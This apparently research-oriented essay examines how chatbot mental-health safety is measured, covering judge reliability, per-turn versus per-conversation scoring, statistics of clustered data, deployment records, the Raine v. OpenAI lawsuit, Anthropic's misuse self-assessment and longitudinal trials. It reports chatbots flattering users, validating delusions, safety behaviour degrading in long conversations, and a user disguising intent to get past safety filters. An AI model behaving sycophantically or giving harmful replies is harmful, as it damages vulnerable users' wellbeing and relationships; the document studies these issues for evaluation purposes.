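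The coefficients in the last two rows of the table give opposite results. Both subtract the agreement expected by chance, but they estimate it differently. Most single messages are safe, so alpha counts much of the agreement on "safe" as chance, while AC1 counts less of it. Depending on the coefficient, a researcher could truthfully report that the psychologists agreed either less or more about messages than about conversations. Anyone who calls one unit more reliable than another should therefore name the coefficient, and preferably also report how often raters agreed on the risky cases alone.

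Rein and colleagues had even more trouble with small units. When they asked clinicians to label the safety of each turn in a conversation, agreement was about 0.03, barely better than chance. On the same conversations, agreement reached 0.64 when the clinicians checked the final reply against a list of specific requirements. The researchers then dropped their planned analysis of how replies deteriorate over a conversation. However, the more precise questions may account for much of the improvement, since it is easier to agree on whether a reply names a crisis line than on whether it is safe.

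The same team rescored its transcripts, giving credit for anything in any reply, as CarryOnBench does for usefulness, instead of only for the final reply. Under this rule, models met an additional 13.5% of the requirements, and the LLM judges' agreement with the clinicians fell from 0.81 to 0.61. The lower agreement doesn't show that scoring the final reply is better because, as Rein and colleagues note, the clinicians had instructions to grade the final reply, so a judge following any other rule was bound to disagree with them. The increase in requirements met varied between models, so the choice of rule also changes the gaps between their scores.

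SIM-VAIL includes some human ratings of both single exchanges and whole conversations. When 27 doctors rated single exchanges, the correlation was 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange and 0.49 between a doctor and the LLM judge. A psychiatrist who rated 270 whole conversations agreed with the conversation judge at 0.73, on a somewhat different measure. Whole conversations may well be easier to judge consistently, but this psychiatrist had helped design the test, while the doctors had only an instruction sheet.

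### Whether the judge should read the history

The judge in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* didn't see the conversation history, to guard against what its researchers call information leakage, in which impressions of earlier replies affect later scores. The problem would be worst for anyone measuring a trend. If the judge becomes harsher as bad replies accumulate, the scores will get worse even when the chatbot's behaviour doesn't, and the tester can't tell whether the judge or the chatbot has changed.

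*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts in a session affect the next one. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, online comments and meals, with each item presented either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier verdicts moved the next one towards the majority by about five percentage points on average, and five had as much influence as fifty. The effect was about twice as large for items on which the model had been unsure when it judged them alone. A run of "no" had about one and a half times the effect of a run of "yes", so a safety judge that has just failed several replies may be especially prone to failing the next.

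These judges were influenced by their own earlier verdicts, and a tester can remove that influence without hiding the conversation. Temkit recommends a fresh session for each item. For a chatbot transcript, this would mean judging each reply in a new session that includes the conversation up to that reply but not the judge's previous scores.

The judge would still know how the chatbot had behaved earlier, and that knowledge can legitimately affect the score because earlier messages can change what a reply means. A judge who sees only one exchange avoids leakage from earlier behavior but misses these changes in meaning.

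The test suggested earlier, which places the same reply after different histories, can also reveal leakage. Suppose a chatbot flatters a user's hopeless business plan and then correctly answers a question about train times. The score for the second reply shouldn't depend on the flattery. If it does, the judge is carrying over an impression from the first reply.

Replacing the history with a summary that includes the outcome, as *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* does, can introduce its own bias. A judge told that a suicide crisis is coming may treat an ordinary early reply as a missed warning. Early replies did score worse in that study. Excluding replies that made no difference, 52% improved the user's situation at the first stage of the crisis, compared with 65% at the fourth. SIM-VAIL found the opposite trend, as replies became more concerning over time, although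 its exchange judge couldn't see the history either.

Differences between the users probably explain more of this contrast than differences between the judges. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, the user's messages were written in advance and became more explicit about the crisis, which makes the crisis easier to recognise. SIM-VAIL's simulated users adapted to each chatbot and tried to make it fail. So a tester who hides the history can still get a trend in either direction, depending on how the user is simulated.

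Short contexts also reduce how much the judge has to read. In a conversation of eight exchanges, a judge that rereads everything before scoring each reply reads 36 exchanges instead of 8. Scoring only a sample of replies both with and without the history, and publishing both results, would take less reading. Weilnhammer and colleagues used both kinds of judging in their rewriting experiment. For the first reply after the rewritten one, the judge read the whole conversation, so the safer reply it had just read might have made it more lenient. For the five-exchange follow-up, the judge saw one exchange at a time. The follow-up is better evidence that the chatbot's behaviour changed, because from the second exchange onwards the judge did not see the rewritten reply or the answer to it.

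### Reporting the whole trajectory

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an April 2026 opinion article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that the dialogue should be the basic unit of mental health evaluation. They object to giving it a single grade and want reports to show when the chatbot first confirms a delusion or enables harm, whether this builds up, how early the chatbot offers help, and whether it keeps offering. They would keep tests of the final reply for acute dangers. Their proposal thus evaluates the dialogue but relies on scores for each turn to describe it.

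They also suggest estimating how many turns pass before the first high-risk sign. The estimate has to account for conversations that never show one. In one analysis, Weilnhammer and colleagues calculated the average number of exchanges before a score of 5 or more, and entered 10 for conversations that never reached that score. This gives a chatbot that never failed the same result as one that failed at the tenth exchange.

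Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a trial, and their solution works here too. At each exchange, the tester divides the number of first failures by the number of conversations still running without one. Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations fail at the first exchange, 20 more end there without failing, and 7 of the remaining 70 fail at the second. The chance of getting through two exchanges safely is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Counting the 20 short conversations as safe would give 83%. The method assumes that those 20 would have failed at the same rate as the others, which may be wrong if users tend to leave when a conversation is going badly.

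A tester can also group trajectories by shape. Weilnhammer and colleagues found four shapes: concern stayed low, rose gradually, rose early and stayed high, or rose and then fell. Grouping by shape distinguishes a chatbot that recovers from one that has the same average concern but doesn't recover. But the groups overlapped a good deal, scoring 0.32 on a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups, so the share of conversations in each group is more useful than the label on any one conversation.

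Trajectories are made up of scores for small units, so raters' disagreements about those units affect the trajectories too. The psychologists' labels can support a claim that a chatbot began to fail around the fourth exchange, but not that it began at the fourth rather than the fifth. Morrin and colleagues add that a transcript can't reveal a person's mental state. Two people in very different mental states may write similar things, and the patients at greatest risk sometimes say the least. A rising curve for the chatbot's behaviour therefore doesn't measure how the user is doing.

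### How much data 6,329 exchanges contain

Scoring each exchange gives SIM-VAIL nearly eight times as many scores as scoring each conversation, but not eight times as much information. The earlier formula for correlated replies, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls the design effect, shows how much less. SIM-VAIL has 6,329 ÷ 810 = 7.8 exchanges per conversation. If the correlation between exchanges in the same conversation is 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of

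1 + (7.8 − 1) × 0.5 = 4.4

and the 6,329 exchanges carry about as much information as 1,440 independent ones. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, so it is worth seeing how the result changes with it:

| Correlation within a conversation | Equivalent independent exchanges | Margin of error, compared with independent exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,329 | 1.0 times |
| 0.1 | 3,760 | 1.3 times |
| 0.3 | 2,080 | 1.7 times |
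| 0.5 | 1,440 | 2.1 times |
| 1 | 810 | 2.8 times |

Longer conversations don't add much information. If the correlation between exchanges in a conversation is 0.5, even an endless conversation gives no more information than two independent exchanges, because the limit is 1 divided by the correlation.

Clustering also makes a clean result less reassuring. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that it raises the chance of finding no failures. If 1% of replies fail independently, a test of 1,000 replies has a 0.004% chance of finding none. If instead every reply fails in 1% of conversations and none fails in the rest, a test of 100 conversations with ten replies each has a 37% chance of finding none.

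*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation between scores within a group from the data instead of assuming it. The result matches the ordinary formula when those scores are unrelated, and counts each group as one observation when they are identical. A simpler option is to average the scores within each conversation and compare the averages, as Keeman and Keeman did with 70 conversations per model instead of 700 replies.

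The conversations themselves are also related to each other. Keeman and Keeman's 70 conversations came from 14 scripts. SIM-VAIL's 810 came from 270 combinations of a profile and a chatbot, each run three times, and scores within a combination correlated at 0.75. By the same formula, the 810 conversations carry about as much information as 324 independent ones. For a claim about users in general, the number of profiles, 30, matters more than either count of conversations, because running a profile again shows nothing about people it doesn't resemble.

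In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) looked for associations between measurements of each turn and labels for manipulation in 202 conversations between people and chatbots. When he treated turns as independent, 65 associations were statistically significant. After he allowed for dependence between turns, mainly by resampling whole conversations instead of single turns, 30 of the 65 were no longer significant. That proportion may not be typical, because the conversations came from only four people, one of whom supplied 79% of the turns. On three public collections of dialogue, the same correction removed none of the significant associations in two and about 5% in the third.

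## Records from deployed chatbots

Researchers instructed many of the simulated users in these experiments to provoke failures, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Companies that run chatbots have records of conversations with real people and publish some figures from them. A few outside researchers have collected similar records by asking users to donate their chat histories.

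### Users, messages and conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives each estimate both as a share of the users active in a given week and as a share of messages:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | First share ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
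| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The share of users is larger because a single conversation is enough to count someone for the week, while the same person's messages about homework or recipes still go into the total number of messages. If both columns counted the same signs, they would be related like this:

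relevant messages per affected user = messages per average user × share of messages ÷ share of users

If the average user sends 30 messages a week, each affected user would send about ten messages showing suicidal intent, four showing signs of psychosis or mania, or six showing emotional attachment.

The two suicide figures use slightly different definitions, however. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Under a single definition, the first figure would be higher or the second lower, so the true ratio is probably more than 3 and the ten messages are an upper limit.

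Dataconomy (2025) converted the 0.15% of weekly users into more than a million people a week, since ChatGPT then had over 800 million weekly users. That sounds far more alarming than 0.05% of messages, though both come from the same set of estimates. The number of people also depends on the period measured. Over a year, the share would still be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, but 7.8% if they were different people each week.

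OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures a lot. A classifier that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce the 0.01% figure for psychosis or mania even if nobody had either.

These percentages describe what users wrote, not how ChatGPT replied, so none of them is a failure rate. OpenAI did report that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. But it chose those conversations because models were likely to fail them, so the other 9% can't be used to estimate how many of a million people received a reply that fell short. OpenAI also estimated that, in real use, replies on this subject that fell short of its standards had become 65% less common, but it didn't give the rate before or after.

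*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* gives failure rates from real use. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. An LLM judge read up to five exchanges at a time and scored the last reply from 1 to 7 for safety. The researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst reply and each user the score of their worst conversation. Scores of 3 or less counted as high-risk.

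Depending on the country, 21% to 26% of health conversations were high-risk, but 52% to 62% of users had at least one high-risk conversation. The 754 people who asked about health averaged about 21 health conversations each. If everyone had exactly that many and the risk were independent each time, more than 99% of users would have had a high-risk conversation. The real share is much lower, presumably because some people asked about health only once or twice and because high-risk conversations cluster among certain users.

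Anthropic's researchers counted a subtler kind of risk per conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leads the user to form distorted beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A summary of the study, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, puts severe potential for distorted beliefs at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted values at 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions at 1 in 6,000. If no conversation had more than one kind, the combined rate would be about 1 in 700.

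If every conversation carried the same risk, someone who has 200 a year would have a 14% chance of at least one with severe potential for distorted beliefs. But the rates were much higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle, so the share of users affected is probably smaller than this calculation suggests, while those who often ask Claude about their relationships face a higher risk.

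### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, a chatbot correctly points to a suicide hotline when the user first mentions intent, but many messages later gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. A test that scored only the first reply would miss the later failure.

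In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations, but it didn't specify whether this was a share of replies or of conversations. A 95% success rate per conversation would be fairly good for a hard test, but the same rate per reply would mean that 64% of 20-reply conversations contain at least one failure, assuming failures are independent.

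In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

Conversation length can also distort comparisons between models. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The researchers mention longer conversations as one possible cause. Each conversation is rated by its worst reply, so a longer one has more chances to be rated high-risk. They adjusted for topic and country but apparently not for length. Because they scored every health reply, the share of high-risk replies for each model would help show whether length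 explains the rise.

### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) describes what they allege OpenAI's monitoring recorded.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for signs of self-harm, and flagged 377 messages. Its confidence was above 50% for 181 of them and above 90% for 23. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, the software could also have looked for patterns across whole conversations, but OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. The last image Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. If so, the software scored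 the image without taking into account the months of messages before it.

These flags may look less alarming as a share of Adam's messages than as a weekly count. The complaint describes more than 300 chats a day by April. If that means 300 messages, 20 flags a week are about 1% of them, and an alarm based on the flagged share might never have gone off. The weekly count rose about eightfold, but Adam's use also rose, from a few dozen chats a day in January, so the share may have changed little. An alarm based on the count would also pick out a novelist who spends weeks writing about suicide, and someone would still have to read the conversations to tell the novelist from Adam.

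OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of his chat history shows the chatbot did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also cited his statements that he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI accuses him of breaking its terms of use and disguising his intentions to get around the safety filters. The family's lawyer disputes this account.

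Both sides' counts could be correct, but neither shows what caused the death. More than 100 referrals to help would count heavily under a rule that credits good advice anywhere in the history, but they wouldn't offset a single dangerous reply under the worst-reply rule.

The Raines also say that GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but 73.5% in the multi-turn tests that OpenAI published with GPT-5. They argue that the single-prompt tests gave a false impression of safety. That is plausible, but the newer tests may also have contained harder requests, in which case the number of turns explains only part of the drop.

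In January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy in San Francisco coordinated the case with about a dozen similar ones. (The count is 12 in MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) and 13 in Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026).) He paused them until a trial judge took over, and there appears to have been no ruling on liability since. Other plaintiffs have continued to sue, including eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

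### Adding up flags across an account

Anthropic has a system that combines flags over time, though it is meant to catch people who misuse Claude, not to protect users in distress. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation so far. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation to write its reply.

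The scored unit is the whole conversation, which gets a new verdict after every reply. The record of refusals also lets Anthropic separate users who only tried to misuse Claude from those who succeeded.

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures are based on comparison with another classifier rather than with confirmed misuse, so harms that both miss don't lower the 78%. Self-assessment has also found misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. Zhang and colleagues report that it has uncovered large-scale cases since it began running in June 2026.

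If harmful conversations are rare, most flags would be false, as in the earlier harassment example. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, self-assessment would flag about 780 harmful and 10,000 harmless conversations per million.

Looking at accounts instead of conversations reduces the problem. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety staff. Suppose three flagged conversations in a day were enough to trigger a review:

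| Account | Chance of at least one flag | Chance of at least three flags |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmless conversations | 18% | 0.1% |
| 5 harmful conversations | 99.9% | 93% |

Requiring three flags removes nearly all the false alarms and still catches most of the harmful accounts. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is too optimistic. Someone who teaches computer security might get a false flag in every other conversation, and if the classifier misses a harmful user once because of their wording, it will probably miss them again. The rule also can't catch somebody who needs only one conversation to do harm.

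OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a person-level safety measure for users at risk, which lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may notify. Automated systems and trained reviewers contribute to the decision to notify. A false alarm could reveal something very private to that contact, so it makes sense for a person to check the case first.

### What users said in earlier conversations

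A chatbot may also need information from an earlier conversation to give safe advice. To measure how much this matters, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* used a language model to extract lasting facts about each user, such as a chronic illness or a medicine, from that person's earlier conversations. The judge then rescored the same replies using this profile. Kempermann and colleagues had used a similar method with invented users.

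This was possible for 5,657 of the conversations. With the profile, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country, for example from 29% to 44% in India. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk became high-risk, while only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness and lifestyle advice, by 26 to 30 points, although this had been among the safest topics. An exercise plan that suits most people can injure someone recovering from surgery.

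The profiles contain only what the user had told ChatGPT before that conversation, which makes the comparison fairer than giving the judge facts the user never disclosed. But the records go back to December 2022, when ChatGPT couldn't draw on earlier conversations. A low score from that period shows that the advice was risky for the user, but the model had no access to the information that made it risky. As in Kempermann and colleagues' study, the judge may also have scored some replies lower merely because the profile listed illnesses.

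OpenAI has built something similar into ChatGPT. A model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier signs of serious risk, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, though the starting rates are again not given. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could matter more than one in a single reply, because a false note that someone is suicidal might affect several later conversations.

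### What happened outside the chat

Austin's distinction between an act and its effects applies to all these records. OpenAI counted signs of distress, the health researchers scored risk, and Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment. None of them found out what the users did next. The Raines say they learned of ChatGPT's part in their son's death only by searching his devices afterwards.

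Users' ratings can't fill this gap. According to the newsletter theslowai, the Claude conversations with the highest approval ratings were also the most likely to disempower the user.

Classifiers also detect only the harms that their developers have defined. Self-assessment screens for potentially harmful requests, so it might well miss the medicine conversation, where the user hasn't necessarily made one. A classifier for suicidal intent would miss that conversation too. A classifier for mania might flag the lack of sleep as a sign of illness in the user, but it wouldn't record that the chatbot approved of the plan.

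Even for the harms it targets, a classifier's misses are hard to count. One of the health researchers read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk and found a specific fault in every one, but finding the dangerous replies that the judge missed would require reading conversations it had not flagged. If a classifier flags 0.01% of messages, all correctly, and misses an equal number of harmful ones, a reader would have to go through about 10,000 unflagged messages, on average, to find one miss.

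Outside researchers can seldom do this. Anthropic acknowledges that they have had to rely on either companies' own analyses, which often focus on what the companies want to know, or public datasets, which over-represent casual use. In spring 2026 it let three outside institutions design and run studies on Claude's usage data. Researchers don't need a company's permission to study donated chat histories, but the donors in the four-country study were crowdworkers who were paid to share their chats. People with the most troubling conversations may have been the least willing to share them.

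## Studies that follow people across many conversations

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about every quarrel with their sister. Each time, the chatbot offers sympathy and suggests leaving things for a few days. No reply breaks a rule and no conversation moves towards anything dangerous, but four months later the user has stopped phoning the sister. If the chatbot contributed to that, a judge couldn't identify a conversation where it failed. *Interaction harms* are gradual changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships caused by repeated use of a chatbot. Dependence on it is the usual example.

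Most safety tests would miss such harms, and longer transcripts would solve only part of the problem. Many tests treat all users alike, and multi-turn tests often assume that the user has harmful intent. The tests also measure what the chatbot writes, not how it affects the user. Simulated users can't show that effect unless researchers have checked that real people react the same way. The alternative is to use the person as the unit of scoring, by measuring something like loneliness or dependence before and after weeks of use.

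### Assigned use and chosen use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks in a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

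The assigned conditions made no statistically significant difference to any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition. Only the comparison between conditions tests cause and effect, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more often, or a bad month may have increased both loneliness and use.

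The transcripts did differ between conditions, in how both the chatbot and the users behaved. Someone scoring the conversations would therefore have found differences that didn't show up in the outcomes. Perhaps those differences didn't matter, or perhaps the trial was too small. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, but the researchers assigned people, so the sample size is 981. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a trial needs roughly

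people per group = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The trial had about 327 people in each of its three groups (text and two voices), so the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about 0.22. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether using one at all made people lonelier.

### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI companionship at UK AISI and Oxford. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made the chatbot warmer or colder by a chosen amount using a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal calculations. They assigned each person to one of five levels of "relationship-seeking", to emotional topics or politics, and to a chatbot with or without memory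 of earlier conversations.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness about conversations ending rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with the warm versions. A company that watched only its session ratings would have concluded that the warm chatbot was losing its hold on people. (Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it wasn't a steady build-up.)

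It is less clear that anyone was harmed. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People assigned to emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the topic made no difference a month later. This is some evidence that the effect requires repeated conversations, but recency could explain part of the difference, because people in the second study had talked to the chatbot a month before the final survey, while those in the first had only just finished. Compared with the one-conversation group, people who discussed emotional topics for a month were no worse off, and those who discussed politics were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have deprived people of a benefit instead of harming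 them directly.

They also report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a signal of dependency. This figure is less worrying than it sounds, because wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The comparison between assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern.

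### When every reply has a score

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports another UK AISI trial, in which 2,302 UK adults had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. The advice group's wellbeing was slightly lower than the control group's straight after the conversation but no different at the follow-up.

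An automated grader checked every reply for harm. After a manual review of the flagged replies, the researchers judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful, but 0.96% of participants (22 people) would have received at least one. The two figures are consistent if conversations had about 11 replies each and no participant received more than one harmful reply.

Nobody saw the harmful replies because the software filtered them out and generated new ones. That was clearly right, but it means the trial can't test the assumption behind safety scores for single replies, that people who receive harmful replies come to harm.

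Some other scores were related to whether people followed the advice. People were more likely to follow it after conversations that contained more suggestions relative to their length. A general sycophancy score and participants' own ratings of how safe the advice was didn't predict this, although flattery and validation-seeking did in an analysis added afterwards. These correlations are with influence, which is harmful only if the advice is bad. Still, people followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice, so a bad reply might well have had consequences.

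### Trials from 2026

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main long-term risk of a flattering chatbot may be its effect on users' other relationships. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks.

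People rated the sycophantic conversations as more helpful than the neutral ones, and felt better and more understood after them. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social contact, at 5.51 out of 7 versus 5.70 in the neutral group. Session ratings were therefore higher for the version with the worse outcome. The drop in satisfaction was associated with how understood people felt by the chatbot compared with how understood they felt by other people, and feeling understood by the chatbot didn't explain it alone. A judge can't make that comparison from a transcript, because half of it concerns the user's friends and family.

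The difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt no less understood by them. The sycophantic group was more willing to ask the chatbot for advice from early in the study, and this difference persisted. In a separate experiment, a single sycophantic conversation made people expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. Testers may therefore be able to detect some apparently long-term harms after one conversation, provided they ask the user about them.

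*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) followed 992 people through five daily conversations with a chatbot about relationships. Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day and revealed more about themselves, but their ratings of how appropriate they found its replies stayed flat. Every group had a chatbot and closeness rose in all of them, so random assignment doesn't show that the conversations caused the rise. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) illustrates the problem. Loneliness fell over a week among people who talked to a companion chatbot, but it also fell in the control group, possibly because daily check-ins felt caring.

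Two smaller studies compared chatbots with other activities. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days and found no significant overall effect on social health. A trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, twice the drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people felt no more dependent on AI after friendly chats than after keeping a journal.

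The trials also found changes in opposite directions. Participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot rose over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, but fell by 1.7 points a week in Kirk and colleagues'. The models, topics and schedules all differed, so it is hard to say why.

### Why these trials are difficult

One complication is that Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chatbot after every conversation, while many products remember earlier ones. When researchers did assign memory at random, it changed little. Kirk and colleagues found no effect on ratings or health, though users saw a chatbot with memory as slightly more like a friend. In the DeepMind trial, the memory group took up less advice than the control group on the first day, before the chatbot had anything to remember, so the instructions given to the chatbot probably caused the difference. However, these studies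 tested only a few days or weeks of notes, which is weak evidence about commercial chatbots that may hold years of history.

Participants also use other chatbots. A third of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, and researchers can't easily stop a control group from doing so at home. If a chatbot has an effect of 0.20 standard deviations and a quarter of the control group uses something similar, the trial would measure an effect of 0.15 and would need almost 80% more people to detect it. Akbulut and colleagues checked whether outside use changed their results and found that it didn't.

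Keeping people in a study gets much harder the longer it runs. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion service, about a year apart and without random assignment.

| Study | Length | What people had to do | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Two to three weeks | One conversation and a follow-up | About 5% |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Five sessions | 10% |
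| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | 21 sessions | 11% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, chatbot groups | Three weeks | 12 sessions | 16% |
| *Living with AI Companions* | About a year | Two surveys | 63% |

If the people who drop out of a study are those doing worst, the chatbot will look safer than it is. Of the 439 Character.AI users who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, and the survey can't show what happened to the 743 who didn't return. Akbulut and colleagues analysed only the people who finished. Ibrahim and colleagues used the safer method of comparing all participants by the group they were assigned to, and handled missing answers statistically.

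Scoring a person also means linking their conversations to measures of their mental health, which are among the most private kinds of data. In trials about relationships, the transcripts include details about friends and partners who never agreed to take part. Akbulut and colleagues removed or disguised personal details and let participants have their data deleted.

Ethical safeguards make the tested chatbot different from the product. When a pilot of the DeepMind trial showed the chatbot escalating the emotional content of conversations, the researchers changed its instructions for every group. They had to protect participants, but the trial then could not measure the effects of this fault, which might matter a great deal over months.

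Finally, models change faster than researchers can test them. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT during that period. One solution is to test a trait that many models share. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models for relationship-seeking on 100 test prompts and placed them on the same scale as the five versions of their own model. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, where 0 is their model's default and 1 is its warmest setting. Attachment peaked at around 0.5. If trials establish how much of a trait is risky, testers can check new models by scoring single replies, without running a new trial for each one. This assumes that models with the same score affect users in the same way, which would also need testing.

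### Whether a person's outcome can grade a model

An obvious objection is that people become lonely or depressed for many reasons, so their condition after a month says little about the chatbot they used. For an individual, this is correct. The effect of using chatbot A instead of chatbot B on person *i* is

*Y*ᵢ(A) − *Y*ᵢ(B)

where *Y*ᵢ is that person's outcome with each chatbot. Nobody can observe both, because the same person can't live through the same month twice.

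Random assignment makes divorces, redundancies and illnesses about equally common in both groups, so the difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the average effect. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, roughly 6–8% of participants in each condition had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up. The rate was much the same among people who had discussed hobbies, so there was no sign that the advice had caused the worsening. Someone judging the cases one at a time, without that comparison, might have blamed the advice.

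A trial's result applies to everything the researchers assigned, which may include more than a model. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app that combines an AI coach with badges, streaks and weekly mood reports. Any benefit could be credited only to the app as a whole. Kirk and colleagues' design comes closer to grading a model's behaviour, because the versions they compared differed only in the strength of their relationship-seeking behaviour.

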